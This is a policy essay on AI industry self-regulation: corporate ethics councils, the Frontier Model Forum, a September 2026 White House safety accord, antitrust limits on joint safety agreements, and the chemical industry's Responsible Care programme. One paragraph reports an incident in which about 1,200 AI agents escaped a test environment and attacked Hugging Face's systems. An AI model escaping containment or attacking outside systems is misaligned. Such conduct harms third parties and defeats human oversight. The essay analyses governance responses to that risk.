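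The dispute over Google's AI ethics council was about its membership. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter calling for the removal of Kay Coles James because of her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. On April 4 Google ended the council and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

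This was a dispute between Google and its staff, and the council probably never had time to disagree with anyone. Google could have kept James and angered thousands of employees, or removed her and seemed to dismiss an adviser for her politics. It closed the whole council instead, so the less controversial members lost their seats too. Critics had also attacked Axon's board at the start, but Axon kept it, and the members tried to answer the criticism by recruiting a wider range of people. Schuett and colleagues suggest having a separate committee choose the first members. That might have helped Google, because the company would not have had to defend each choice as its own.

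A committee can also end without any disagreement. DeepMind, an AI company with the same owner as Google, appointed a panel of Independent Reviewers for its health unit. The panel published annual reports on the unit's work until the unit moved to Google. Companies often reorganise for reasons unrelated to their advisers, so a promise of outside review can lapse without anyone deciding to break it. A panel's terms could require any new owner or parent division to keep the panel for a fixed period or explain publicly why it won't.

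### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced its council in October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*. The members study how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. They advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, for instance on parental controls. It was clear from the start that the council would advise on products, research and policy, but that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make", according to *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*.

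OpenAI and its council then disagreed over a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the plan on X hours after OpenAI had introduced the council, surprising his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. All eight council members opposed the feature. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", a reference to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot.

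The worry about children was well founded. At one point, OpenAI's age detection system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT had roughly 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults.

OpenAI kept working on adult mode after the warning, but in early March 2026 it postponed the launch indefinitely. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products, that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part, and that the feature was still coming. The council may have influenced the delay, or the faulty age detection may have been enough to cause it.

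The public learned of the council's objection from a newspaper. This weakens OpenAI's statement that it remains accountable, because people can't hold a company to account for overruling its experts if they don't know it did. A short public note with the council's advice and OpenAI's reasons for disagreeing would have been enough.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Far more data exists on Meta's Oversight Board than on any other such body. Meta has to restore or remove individual posts when the board tells it to, but the board's recommendations on Meta's wider policies are only advice. Meta pays for the board through a trust.

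The policy recommendations matter more here, and both the board and Meta keep count of them.

| Who counted | Period | Recommendations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | January 2021 to its 2024 annual report | 317 | 74% implemented, in progress, or work that Meta says it already does |
| Oversight Board | Five years to December 2025 | More than 300 | 75% implemented, according to a news summary |
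| Meta | To December 2025 | 326 | Meta had responded to all 326 |
| Meta | Second half of 2025 | 89 | 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term, 2 with no further updates |

The 74%, about 235 recommendations, comes from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. Besides the recommendations that Meta has carried out, it includes some that Meta hasn't finished and others that Meta says it was already following, for which the board can't take credit. *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025) gives a figure of 75% and describes all of these recommendations as implemented, but the figure is so close to the earlier one that it probably combines the same three groups.

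Meta's figures measure different things from the board's. Turner's (2026) *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* gives the total of 326, which counts Meta's replies, and these could include refusals. The report's appendix lists the status of 89 recommendations, just under a quarter of which Meta had completed. This doesn't contradict the board's figure, since the list seems to leave out recommendations that Meta had dealt with in earlier years.

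The board's count is more trustworthy than a company's account of itself. The Oversight Board (2026) explains in its full annual report that it uses its own method and requires Meta to prove that it has made a change. One result was Meta's 2024 policy of labelling content made or altered with AI. The board has also tried to measure effects on users. After its 2022 decision on protest content from Iran, Instagram posts with a slogan against the country's supreme leader rose by 29%.

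A percentage still doesn't measure how important each recommendation was, so a clearer sentence in one rule counts as much as a new label across all of Meta's platforms. The board could also raise its score by recommending changes that Meta is likely to accept. There is no sign that it has done so, but a committee whose reputation depended on a high score would be tempted to.

The co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board recently joined the managers of the company that runs it, and the combined group now handles strategy, budget and operations. This gives the people who judge Meta more control over their own resources, but it may also make them think more about where the money comes from. In 2026 the board planned a pilot to review Meta's decisions on whole user accounts as well as posts.

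### What the cases have in common

The chief executives of Axon and OpenAI each announced a product publicly before their advisers had been properly heard. Smith went ahead against the chair's pleas, and Altman surprised even his own employees. Advice is much harder to follow after a public announcement, because the company would have to back down in front of customers and investors. A duty to consult is therefore of little use unless it binds both the chief executive and the product teams, and applies before an announcement as well as before a launch.

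The companies also decided whether to keep their committees. Google closed its council, and Axon replaced its board with a council led by an Axon executive. The Oversight Board is better protected because it is funded through a trust and its decisions on posts are binding. This may partly explain why it has lasted long enough to tally its results.

Outside pressure did more than formal advice in the most heated disputes. Axon paused the drones after the resignations, not after the vote, and Google gave way to a petition from its employees. But Axon dropped its social media tool and kept face recognition off its cameras for six years without a similar crisis, so private advice can work too. It probably works best when a company hasn't yet spent much money or made public promises.

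These cases aren't a fair sample, because outsiders mostly hear about committees when somebody resigns, organises a petition or talks to a reporter. Axon's secrecy rules, for example, required members of its AI Ethics Board to keep quiet if they talked the company out of a product that the public had never heard of. The board wrote in 2019 that its discussions seemed to have changed which products Axon developed, but it couldn't name most of them.

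Failures can go unreported just as easily. A committee that accepts a quiet refusal, or that never says anything a company would want to refuse, makes no news. OpenAI's council would have looked like one of these committees if The Wall Street Journal hadn't reported its warning. The known cases therefore can't show how often companies follow advice. They are better evidence of how things go wrong and which rules might have prevented it.

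### Would a joint body be different?

Each of these committees advised one company, whose chief executive could act on the advice the same day. A committee of the Frontier Model Forum would advise six rival companies, which would have to agree before acting together. This could make its advice easier or harder to follow.

Advice given to the whole industry would be easier to follow when a company's main worry is losing business to a competitor. Axon's former board members feared that if Axon sold armed drones with good safeguards, its rivals would sell them without any. Axon also could not stop another camera maker from offering the face recognition it had turned down. If all the large firms accept the same advice at the same time, none loses customers to the others. But if one firm refuses, the rest have a reason to refuse as well, and competition law limits what they may agree on.

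A joint committee would have more trouble getting information. Axon's board found that it had the most influence before the company began designing a product. AI companies won't describe unreleased products in front of competitors, so a joint committee would have to meet each firm separately and keep what it was told secret from the others. Otherwise it could advise only on common standards and published practice. Such a committee might have helped write a general rule on age checks, for example, but it would have learned about ChatGPT's adult mode only from Altman's public post.

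Resigning from a joint committee would also be a less targeted protest. When the nine Axon members resigned, it was clear which company they were leaving and why. Advisers who left a joint committee would embarrass all six firms, including any that had taken their side, and each firm could privately blame the others. Firms that had sided with the advisers might put pressure on the one that had caused the dispute, but the advisers might also hesitate to resign because it would be unfair to them. A joint committee could reduce this problem by asking each firm to reply in writing to every recommendation and publishing the replies. Advisers who resigned could then point to the firm that had rejected their advice.

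## To whom does such a body answer?

An industry body answers to its member firms, and those firms can also answer to the body. Both may have to answer to the public as well. In AI, the members have the most power. The bodies rarely seem to use their power over members, and the public depends mainly on outside law to hold either accountable.

| Who answers to whom | Tools | Use so far in AI |
|---|---|---|
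| The body to its member firms | Board seats, votes, fees, the option to leave | Routine |
| Member firms to the body | Admission rules, suspension, expulsion | Admission rules in use; no suspension or expulsion publicly known |
| Both to the public | Published reports, tax filings, audits, regulators, lawsuits | Reports and tax filings common; legal duties mostly new |

### What members and bodies can do to each other

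The Frontier Model Forum's member firms control it through the directors they appoint and the fees they pay. A firm that dislikes the Forum's direction can argue against it on the board, replace the director it appointed or eventually leave. New members commit to at least three years of funding, so Amazon and Meta should be bound until about May 2027. This gives the staff some protection if a member wants to leave over one unwelcome paper.

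The Frontier Model Forum has the most power over a company before admitting it, because it can reject an applicant that doesn't meet its criteria. It also needs some way to respond if a member stops meeting them. MEF Forum's bylaws provide for suspension and expulsion, but the Frontier Model Forum's public criteria don't cover either.

There seems to be no public record of an AI industry body suspending or expelling a company for breaking a safety commitment. Changes in membership lists are poor evidence of expulsion, because companies leave for many reasons. PolicyRisk's *AI Alliance Adds Global Players, Ditches Others Quietly* (2026) reports that MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, told the US government that several companies from China, Canada and Europe had left, but the summary doesn't explain why.

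The Frontier Model Forum had a good occasion to act in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight. The Forum's members must show that they review the safety of their models throughout the models' life. The Forum could have asked OpenAI to show that it still met this condition and published the answer, but there is no public sign that it did.

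The other members had reasons not to push for this. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents since July, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), so a majority of the Forum's six members might have worried about facing the same questions. Expelling OpenAI would have cost the Forum about a sixth of its income. It would also have removed OpenAI from the channel members use to warn each other of dangers, at a time when its warnings were especially valuable.

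Expulsion carries a legal risk too, because a group of companies that shuts out a competitor may face a claim that it organised a boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that expulsion from a buying cooperative is not always automatically illegal, but that it may be if the group has market power or controls something a firm needs to compete. An AI body might meet that condition if customers relied on its approval.

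Smaller penalties would be easier to use. A charter could let the body demand a written explanation within 30 days, suspend a firm's vote while it investigates, or publish a notice that the firm no longer meets a criterion. None of these would cut the firm off from safety warnings. People who don't work for the firm's rivals should decide when to impose them, and an advisory committee could do this well.

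### What the public can find out

The public can read what a body publishes and, if it is a US non-profit, its annual tax return. The return covers the body's directors and finances, but not whether members kept their safety promises. A financial audit doesn't show this either, because it checks the accounts.

A body could fill this gap by reporting which members meet its criteria and the evidence for each. The Frontier Model Forum mostly publishes general guidance.

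Even a very good report would not give readers a vote or the power to enforce the bylaws. Unless a broken promise also breaks a law, they can only criticise the company or stop buying from it.

### When the law gives a promise force

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can act against companies for deceptive practices, which Section 5 of the FTC Act bans. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and it matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

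A case against Google shows how this can apply to an industry code. In 2012 the FTC alleged that Google had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking and had falsely claimed to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, a self-regulatory group. Google paid $22.5 million to settle without admitting liability. Joining the group was voluntary, but Google's public claim to follow the code still had to be true.

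The FTC could fine Google because the company was already under an order from an earlier case. A company that deceives the public for the first time will usually get only an order to stop, and faces fines if it breaks that order. A company's lawyers also have a reason to prefer vague promises. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to disprove, whereas "An outside organisation tests every model before release" is much easier to check.

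The law may also treat the bodies themselves differently. The FTC's power over corporations covers those that work for their own profit or that of their members. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that this power could cover a non-profit association that brings substantial economic benefits to its members. A trade association such as the Frontier Model Forum is therefore probably within the FTC's reach. The Partnership on AI, as a charity, has a better argument that it is outside the FTC's reach.

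State laws now go further by requiring companies to make certain promises. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, summarises four of them. California's law, in force since the start of 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, and Connecticut has passed narrower rules on whistleblowers and on reporting risks inside companies.

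California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, and bars the developer from making materially false statements about its compliance. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but private citizens can't sue under these provisions. The company still writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

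The California law also indirectly gives industry bodies' advice some force, though it gives the bodies no new power. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the Frontier Model Forum recommended a test for biological risks, the recommendation wouldn't bind anyone. But if OpenAI wrote the test into its framework and then skipped it, the attorney general could take OpenAI to court.

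This arrangement could also make companies more cautious about what they promise. A firm that faces a penalty for missing its own target can avoid the penalty by setting a lower target. Outside audits would not solve this if the auditor only checked whether the company followed its framework. Somebody also has to judge whether the framework is good enough.

Companies can also be sued over promises to investors and harm to other companies. Those that sell shares to the public can be liable for material misstatements in the prospectus, including statements about safety. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The article also describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, brought under a California anti-hacking law. That suit doesn't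 depend on whether OpenAI broke a promise to an industry body.

### The White House commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, a new set of public promises by the six companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, although Microsoft had people at the meeting. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary.

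The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main terms, which consist of four "layers of controls and audits":

- Each company will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
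- It will "empower an internal team" to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board of directors will oversee the work, receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices.

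The design resembles financial auditing, where an outside firm and a committee of directors check management's work. At an AI company, a safety team that reports only to the executives who want to release a model can easily be overruled. A direct line to the board lets the team take its objections to the directors.

But all of this makes each company answer to its own board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings or tell a regulator about them. They also don't define "independent". A director with no job at the company may count as independent under stock exchange rules even if the controlling shareholder put them on the board. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can decide who sits on the board.

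The choice of auditor raises a similar problem. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. Each company can therefore pick its own evaluator and negotiate what it will examine. Two companies could both report a clean audit after very different tests. The planned meetings on standards might fix this, but the four layers don't settle questions that a charter normally answers, such as who would chair the meetings, how the companies would vote and whether outsiders could attend.

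Voluntary accords are often criticized for leaving the government's role undefined, and that criticism applies strongly here. The President signed the text, yet it gives no agency the job of receiving reports, approving auditors or checking that the board committees exist. The closing section states only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the framework as a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

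Duball reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the FTC. The FTC still has the legal power to treat it as deception if a company falsely tells its customers that an independent auditor has checked its controls. A company that took two years to hire an auditor would be harder to pursue, because the published terms set no deadline.

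Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams. The accord would be more convincing as a start if the companies published the names of their auditors and committee members. They could do this without a new law, and outsiders could then check two of the four layers almost immediately.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to be careful

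When the companies agree on standards, competition law applies to what they decide. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, are illegal "per se", so a court won't consider whether they did any good. For most others, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits for competition against the harm.

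A joint slowdown could fall into the stricter category. Anthropic can lawfully decide on its own to delay a model until January to run more tests, but if it agrees with Google and OpenAI that none of them will release a new model before then, a court could see competitors limiting output. Customers would have less choice during those months, and no company would have to fear that a rival will release first. The law is such an obstacle because removing that fear is the purpose of the agreement for people worried about safety.

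A good motive may not save an agreement between competitors. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from competing on price, on the ground that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that an industry can't defend a restraint under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is bad for safety. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by showing that their cooperation produces something customers value, such as a test that makes products more trustworthy. An agreement only to wait would be harder to defend this way.

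The antitrust risk varies with the subject, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis of recent statements by officials.

| Closer to ordinary security cooperation | Closer to the line |
|---|---|
| Specific signs of an attack | Release dates |
| Weaknesses in models | Model capabilities under development |
| Malicious uses and incident reports | Investment in training |
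| Defensive techniques | Conditions for deployment and the pace of innovation |

Technical standards also belong nearer the right-hand column, because a standard can shut out a product. aicentral argues in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model has some influence over whether and when a competitor's model passes it. A sensible threshold may well exclude a model because it is dangerous, but the companies that wrote it will have trouble proving that this was their only reason.

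In September 2026, four consumers who pay for AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Much of their case rests on the events of September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

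The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. Competitors can hold the same opinion, and even act the same way, without one. Conspiracies are also rarely formed through public replies to an essay. Still, a court may infer an agreement when one company proposes a joint plan and the others accept it and act on it, and chief executives don't usually endorse a slowdown on the same day. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Whether or not the suit has merit, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep their executives from discussing the pace of development at a joint meeting.

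The President's signature on the Joint Commitment would not protect the companies from such a claim. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that this would not have given them immunity, because only the method Congress had laid down could do so. The promise to meet and set standards is riskier than the four layers, which probably raise little concern because each company applies them to its own models.

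### The boiler case

The best-known warning for a standards body is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society publishes a safety code for boilers, which most US states had written into law. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, sold one with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer.

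John James, an executive of McDonnell & Miller, was the volunteer vice-chairman of the society's committee for this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the committee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurance company. Together they planned a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met the code. The society's staff passed the letter to Hardin, because answering such questions was his job as chairman. He prepared a reply suggesting that a time delay could be dangerous, and it went out on the society's letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

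Hydrolevel found out the next year and complained. The society confirmed that its code did not ban time delays, but by then customers had grown wary of the product. Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller's owner and the insurance company settled, so only the society went to trial. It argued that it had not approved the reply and had gained nothing from it, and that the volunteers had acted for their own reasons.

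The Supreme Court upheld the society's liability by six votes to three. Hardin had apparent authority, meaning that people outside the society could reasonably take his answer as the society's own. The majority also wanted to give the society a reason to prevent such abuse, since it was best placed to do so. The dissenters thought it unfair to impose antitrust damages on a non-profit that had not benefited and whose leaders had known nothing of the plan.

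Much the same could happen in AI. Suppose a small company sells a filter that blocks attempts to misuse a model, and the chairman of an AI body's working group on safeguards comes from a large developer with a competing filter. A customer writes to ask whether the small company's product meets the body's guidance. The chairman answers, on the body's letterhead, that products of that type leave a dangerous gap. The body could have to pay for the lost sales, even if its governing board never saw the letter. A private opinion, clearly labelled as the chairman's own, would carry much less risk for the body.

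The case therefore gives a governing board a practical reason to supervise its committees. Members with a commercial interest in a question should not draft the answer, and at least one person without such an interest should review it. The case also supports GIFCT's rule that its advisory committee speaks with a "single voice", because the rule stops one person from issuing an opinion in the committee's name. The rule doesn't help if the chair has the conflict of interest, as Hardin's part in the boiler case shows.

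An independent adviser is less likely to gain from a competitor's loss, but a body can't rely on independence alone. Hardin didn't work for McDonnell & Miller, and his employer sold insurance, not boiler controls.

### Antitrust clauses and government notices

Many trade associations, like MEF Forum, put an antitrust clause in their bylaws or policies. The clause lists what members should avoid and lets staff or a lawyer stop a discussion. It can also be evidence that the organisation tried to follow the law. It doesn't make an illegal agreement legal, and a court will give it little weight if members ignored it.

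A clause for an AI body needs to be more precise than a list of forbidden topics. Mondaq advises companies to define the cooperation narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information, make their decisions independently and check whether the arrangement could exclude others. Members could share a technique that defeats a model's safeguards without revealing when their next models will come out. The body could recommend a test and let each company decide whether a poor result should delay its release. This is legally safer, but it leaves the most important decision to the company, which is under the most pressure to release the model.

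The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some antitrust protection to companies that notify the government of a joint project. A plaintiff who wins an ordinary antitrust case can collect three times the damages suffered. If the companies filed a proper notice with the Justice Department and the FTC, and their conduct was within its scope, the plaintiff can collect only the actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. The act also requires courts to apply the rule of reason to the activities it covers. PolicyRisk reports that MLCommons files these notices and updates them when members join or leave.

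The notice doesn't stop anyone from suing, and the companies can still lose. Holland & Knight describes the protection for agreements to slow development as only partial. The act covers joint research, production and standards work, and its definitions exclude many agreements that restrict what competitors may sell. A notice describing shared safety tests would therefore probably not cover a side agreement to hold back products.

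Congress extended the act to standards organisations in 2004, but only to those that work openly, with a balance of interests, a fair process and a route for appeals. A closed group of six AI developers might not qualify, so the law gives such a group a financial reason to bring in outsiders. Companies that help write a standard and stand to benefit from it are still exposed to triple damages. If the extension had existed in 1971, it might have reduced what the engineering society owed, but it would not have helped McDonnell & Miller.

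### Does safety work need an exemption?

AI companies and officials argued about this throughout 2026. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team discussed information-sharing and collaboration between AI companies "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was open to new approaches but wanted to keep cracking down on unlawful cooperation.

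In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver of antitrust rules for certain conversations about safety. But OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation.

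The two companies may have had different activities in mind. Lehane compared the work to airlines helping each other with safety, which sounds like sharing information about hazards. Amodei's plan also included common limits on development, which Holland & Knight say might cover computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Both could be right about the law, since companies might need a waiver to agree on limits to training but don't need one to share warnings.

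Officials were cautious about any antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving a personal view, was suspicious because companies were asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time. "All of my alarm bells go off," he said (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). He feared the combination would protect established companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar objection.

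Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official now in charge of antitrust, was more welcoming. On September 17 he said the administration was considering updating its guidance on sharing information about cyber threats to cover threats from AI as well. He also said that any frontier laboratory with a concern to discuss would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one (Nylen, 2026, *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*). This is a little surprising, given how publicly the companies were discussing their legal difficulties. They may have been unsure what to propose, or reluctant to describe their plans to an agency that could prosecute them.

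Companies have less guidance than they used to. In December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had described some safe forms of it, and in February 2026 it began asking the public what should replace them, according to aicentral. A 2014 statement on cyber threats still helps with technical warnings but doesn't settle questions about release dates or the pace of development.

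Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One pointed to "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber is a business lobby and its panel isn't a representative sample, but these experts did not simply support what some of the largest AI companies had asked for.

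Several of them recommended a business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which replies by stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department normally publishes both the request and its reply, so outsiders would also learn what the companies intend to do together. That would improve on the Joint Commitment, which leaves the agenda for its meetings open.

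A letter or a set of guidelines does not bind private plaintiffs or the courts, though according to Mondaq, judges may find agency guidance persuasive. The subscribers who sued in September could have done so even if the department had approved of the companies' plans. Only Congress can completely remove the risk of such lawsuits, and it can ask for something in return, such as federal supervision. Brokers in the United States, for example, regulate themselves through FINRA, which is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

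Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to NDTV Profit. The exemption would make it safer for one company to warn another about a dangerous model, but an agreement to delay that model would still be legally risky.

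## What do older self-regulating industries show?

AI industry bodies are too young to have much of a record, but other industries have regulated themselves for decades. American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct and, for years, assessed their own compliance with it. Nuclear power companies send staff to inspect one another's plants in private. Stockbrokers pay for a body that can fine them or put them out of business, and a federal agency supervises its rules.

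### Chemicals: a code and a public panel

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, because most people didn't distinguish one company from another. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

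In 1988 the US chemical industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care. The association's members changed its bylaws to require every member firm to take part. It had about 185 members, with more than 90% of US capacity for making basic industrial chemicals (Chemical Manufacturers Association, 1991). Its directory lists guiding principles, codes of management practice, self-evaluation by members and a public advisory panel among the programme's parts.

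The six codes contained more than 100 practices, on subjects such as emergency planning, pollution and transport. They required companies to manage these things but didn't set targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing" reductions in waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment and sent it to the association. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

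The Public Advisory Panel had about 15 members at a time, including scientists, environmental campaigners and community organisers. Members were unpaid and met on three or four weekends a year. In its farewell message, the panel wrote that it had helped to shape the codes and had convinced the industry to take a first step towards outside evaluation (American Chemistry Council Public Advisory Panel, 2001). Ernest Partridge, a philosopher who served on the panel for seven years, also writes that members could discuss issues freely. Professional facilitators ran the meetings, company staff left the room for some discussions, and the association printed the panel's yearly letter in its annual report.

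But according to Partridge's *Corporate Self-Regulation*, the association chose the panel's members and most of its agenda, and gave it no research budget. In the late 1990s the association consulted the panel less on plans and more often told it about settled policy. The panel kept raising the awkward subject of the association's lobbying. Members had heard that industry officials met privately with Republican leaders in Congress and virtually wrote a revision of the Clean Water Act. In 2000 the panel also ridiculed the association's new name and slogan, which the association had chosen without consulting it.

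The association disbanded the panel in 2001. Partridge suspects the association had waited for the result of the 2000 presidential election, since it phoned panel members with the news a couple of days after the Supreme Court settled the election in favour of George W. Bush. He argues that a panel would have been more useful to the industry if a Democratic government had been threatening new rules. This is speculation, and the association had cut back the panel's meetings several years earlier, so a gradual loss of interest explains the decision about as well. A successor group ended in 2006.

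Canada's chemical industry kept its equivalent of the American advisory panel. The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *National Advisory Panel* page describes a group that meets twice a year and encourages the association to rethink its policy and lobbying positions. The American panel had asked for outsiders to help choose its successors.

### What happened to pollution

Since 1987, US law has required factories that handle more than a set amount of certain toxic chemicals to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not they belong to a trade association. King and Lenox used these reports to test whether the code worked, comparing members of Responsible Care with non-members from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

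King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of nerve-damaging gas would not count the same as a pound of food colouring. They divided the pounds of each chemical released by the smallest spill of it that a company must report. This threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for the least toxic, so releasing a hundred pounds counts as 100 for the former and 0.02 for the latter. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

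Members started out dirtier than comparable firms. In the simpler of two comparisons, they also improved more slowly than non-members. The second comparison, of changes within each firm or plant, including those that joined or left, found no significant difference. But few firms joined or left in those years, so it rested on few cases. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had made members worse, and more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

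The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members reduced theirs faster after 1990, while members kept to about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier at first because they counted their emissions more carefully.

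A bigger problem is that firms chose whether to join. Heavy polluters had more to gain from membership and may also have found it harder to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons a firm might join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, and Dow joins the programme as a result. Its Louisiana plant is then in the programme too, although the New Jersey officials put no pressure on that plant. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme is a fairer test of the programme's effect.

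On average, the members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, enough to cancel more than three years of the industry's usual progress. The exact figure is less certain than the direction. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study, found increases of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size in several tests and no significant change in others. Part of the method also assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper for the same company to clean up another.

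The results for accidents are better. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants in the programme, depending on the method. Companies may have used the advice on preventing explosions because an explosion is very expensive for the plant's owner, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

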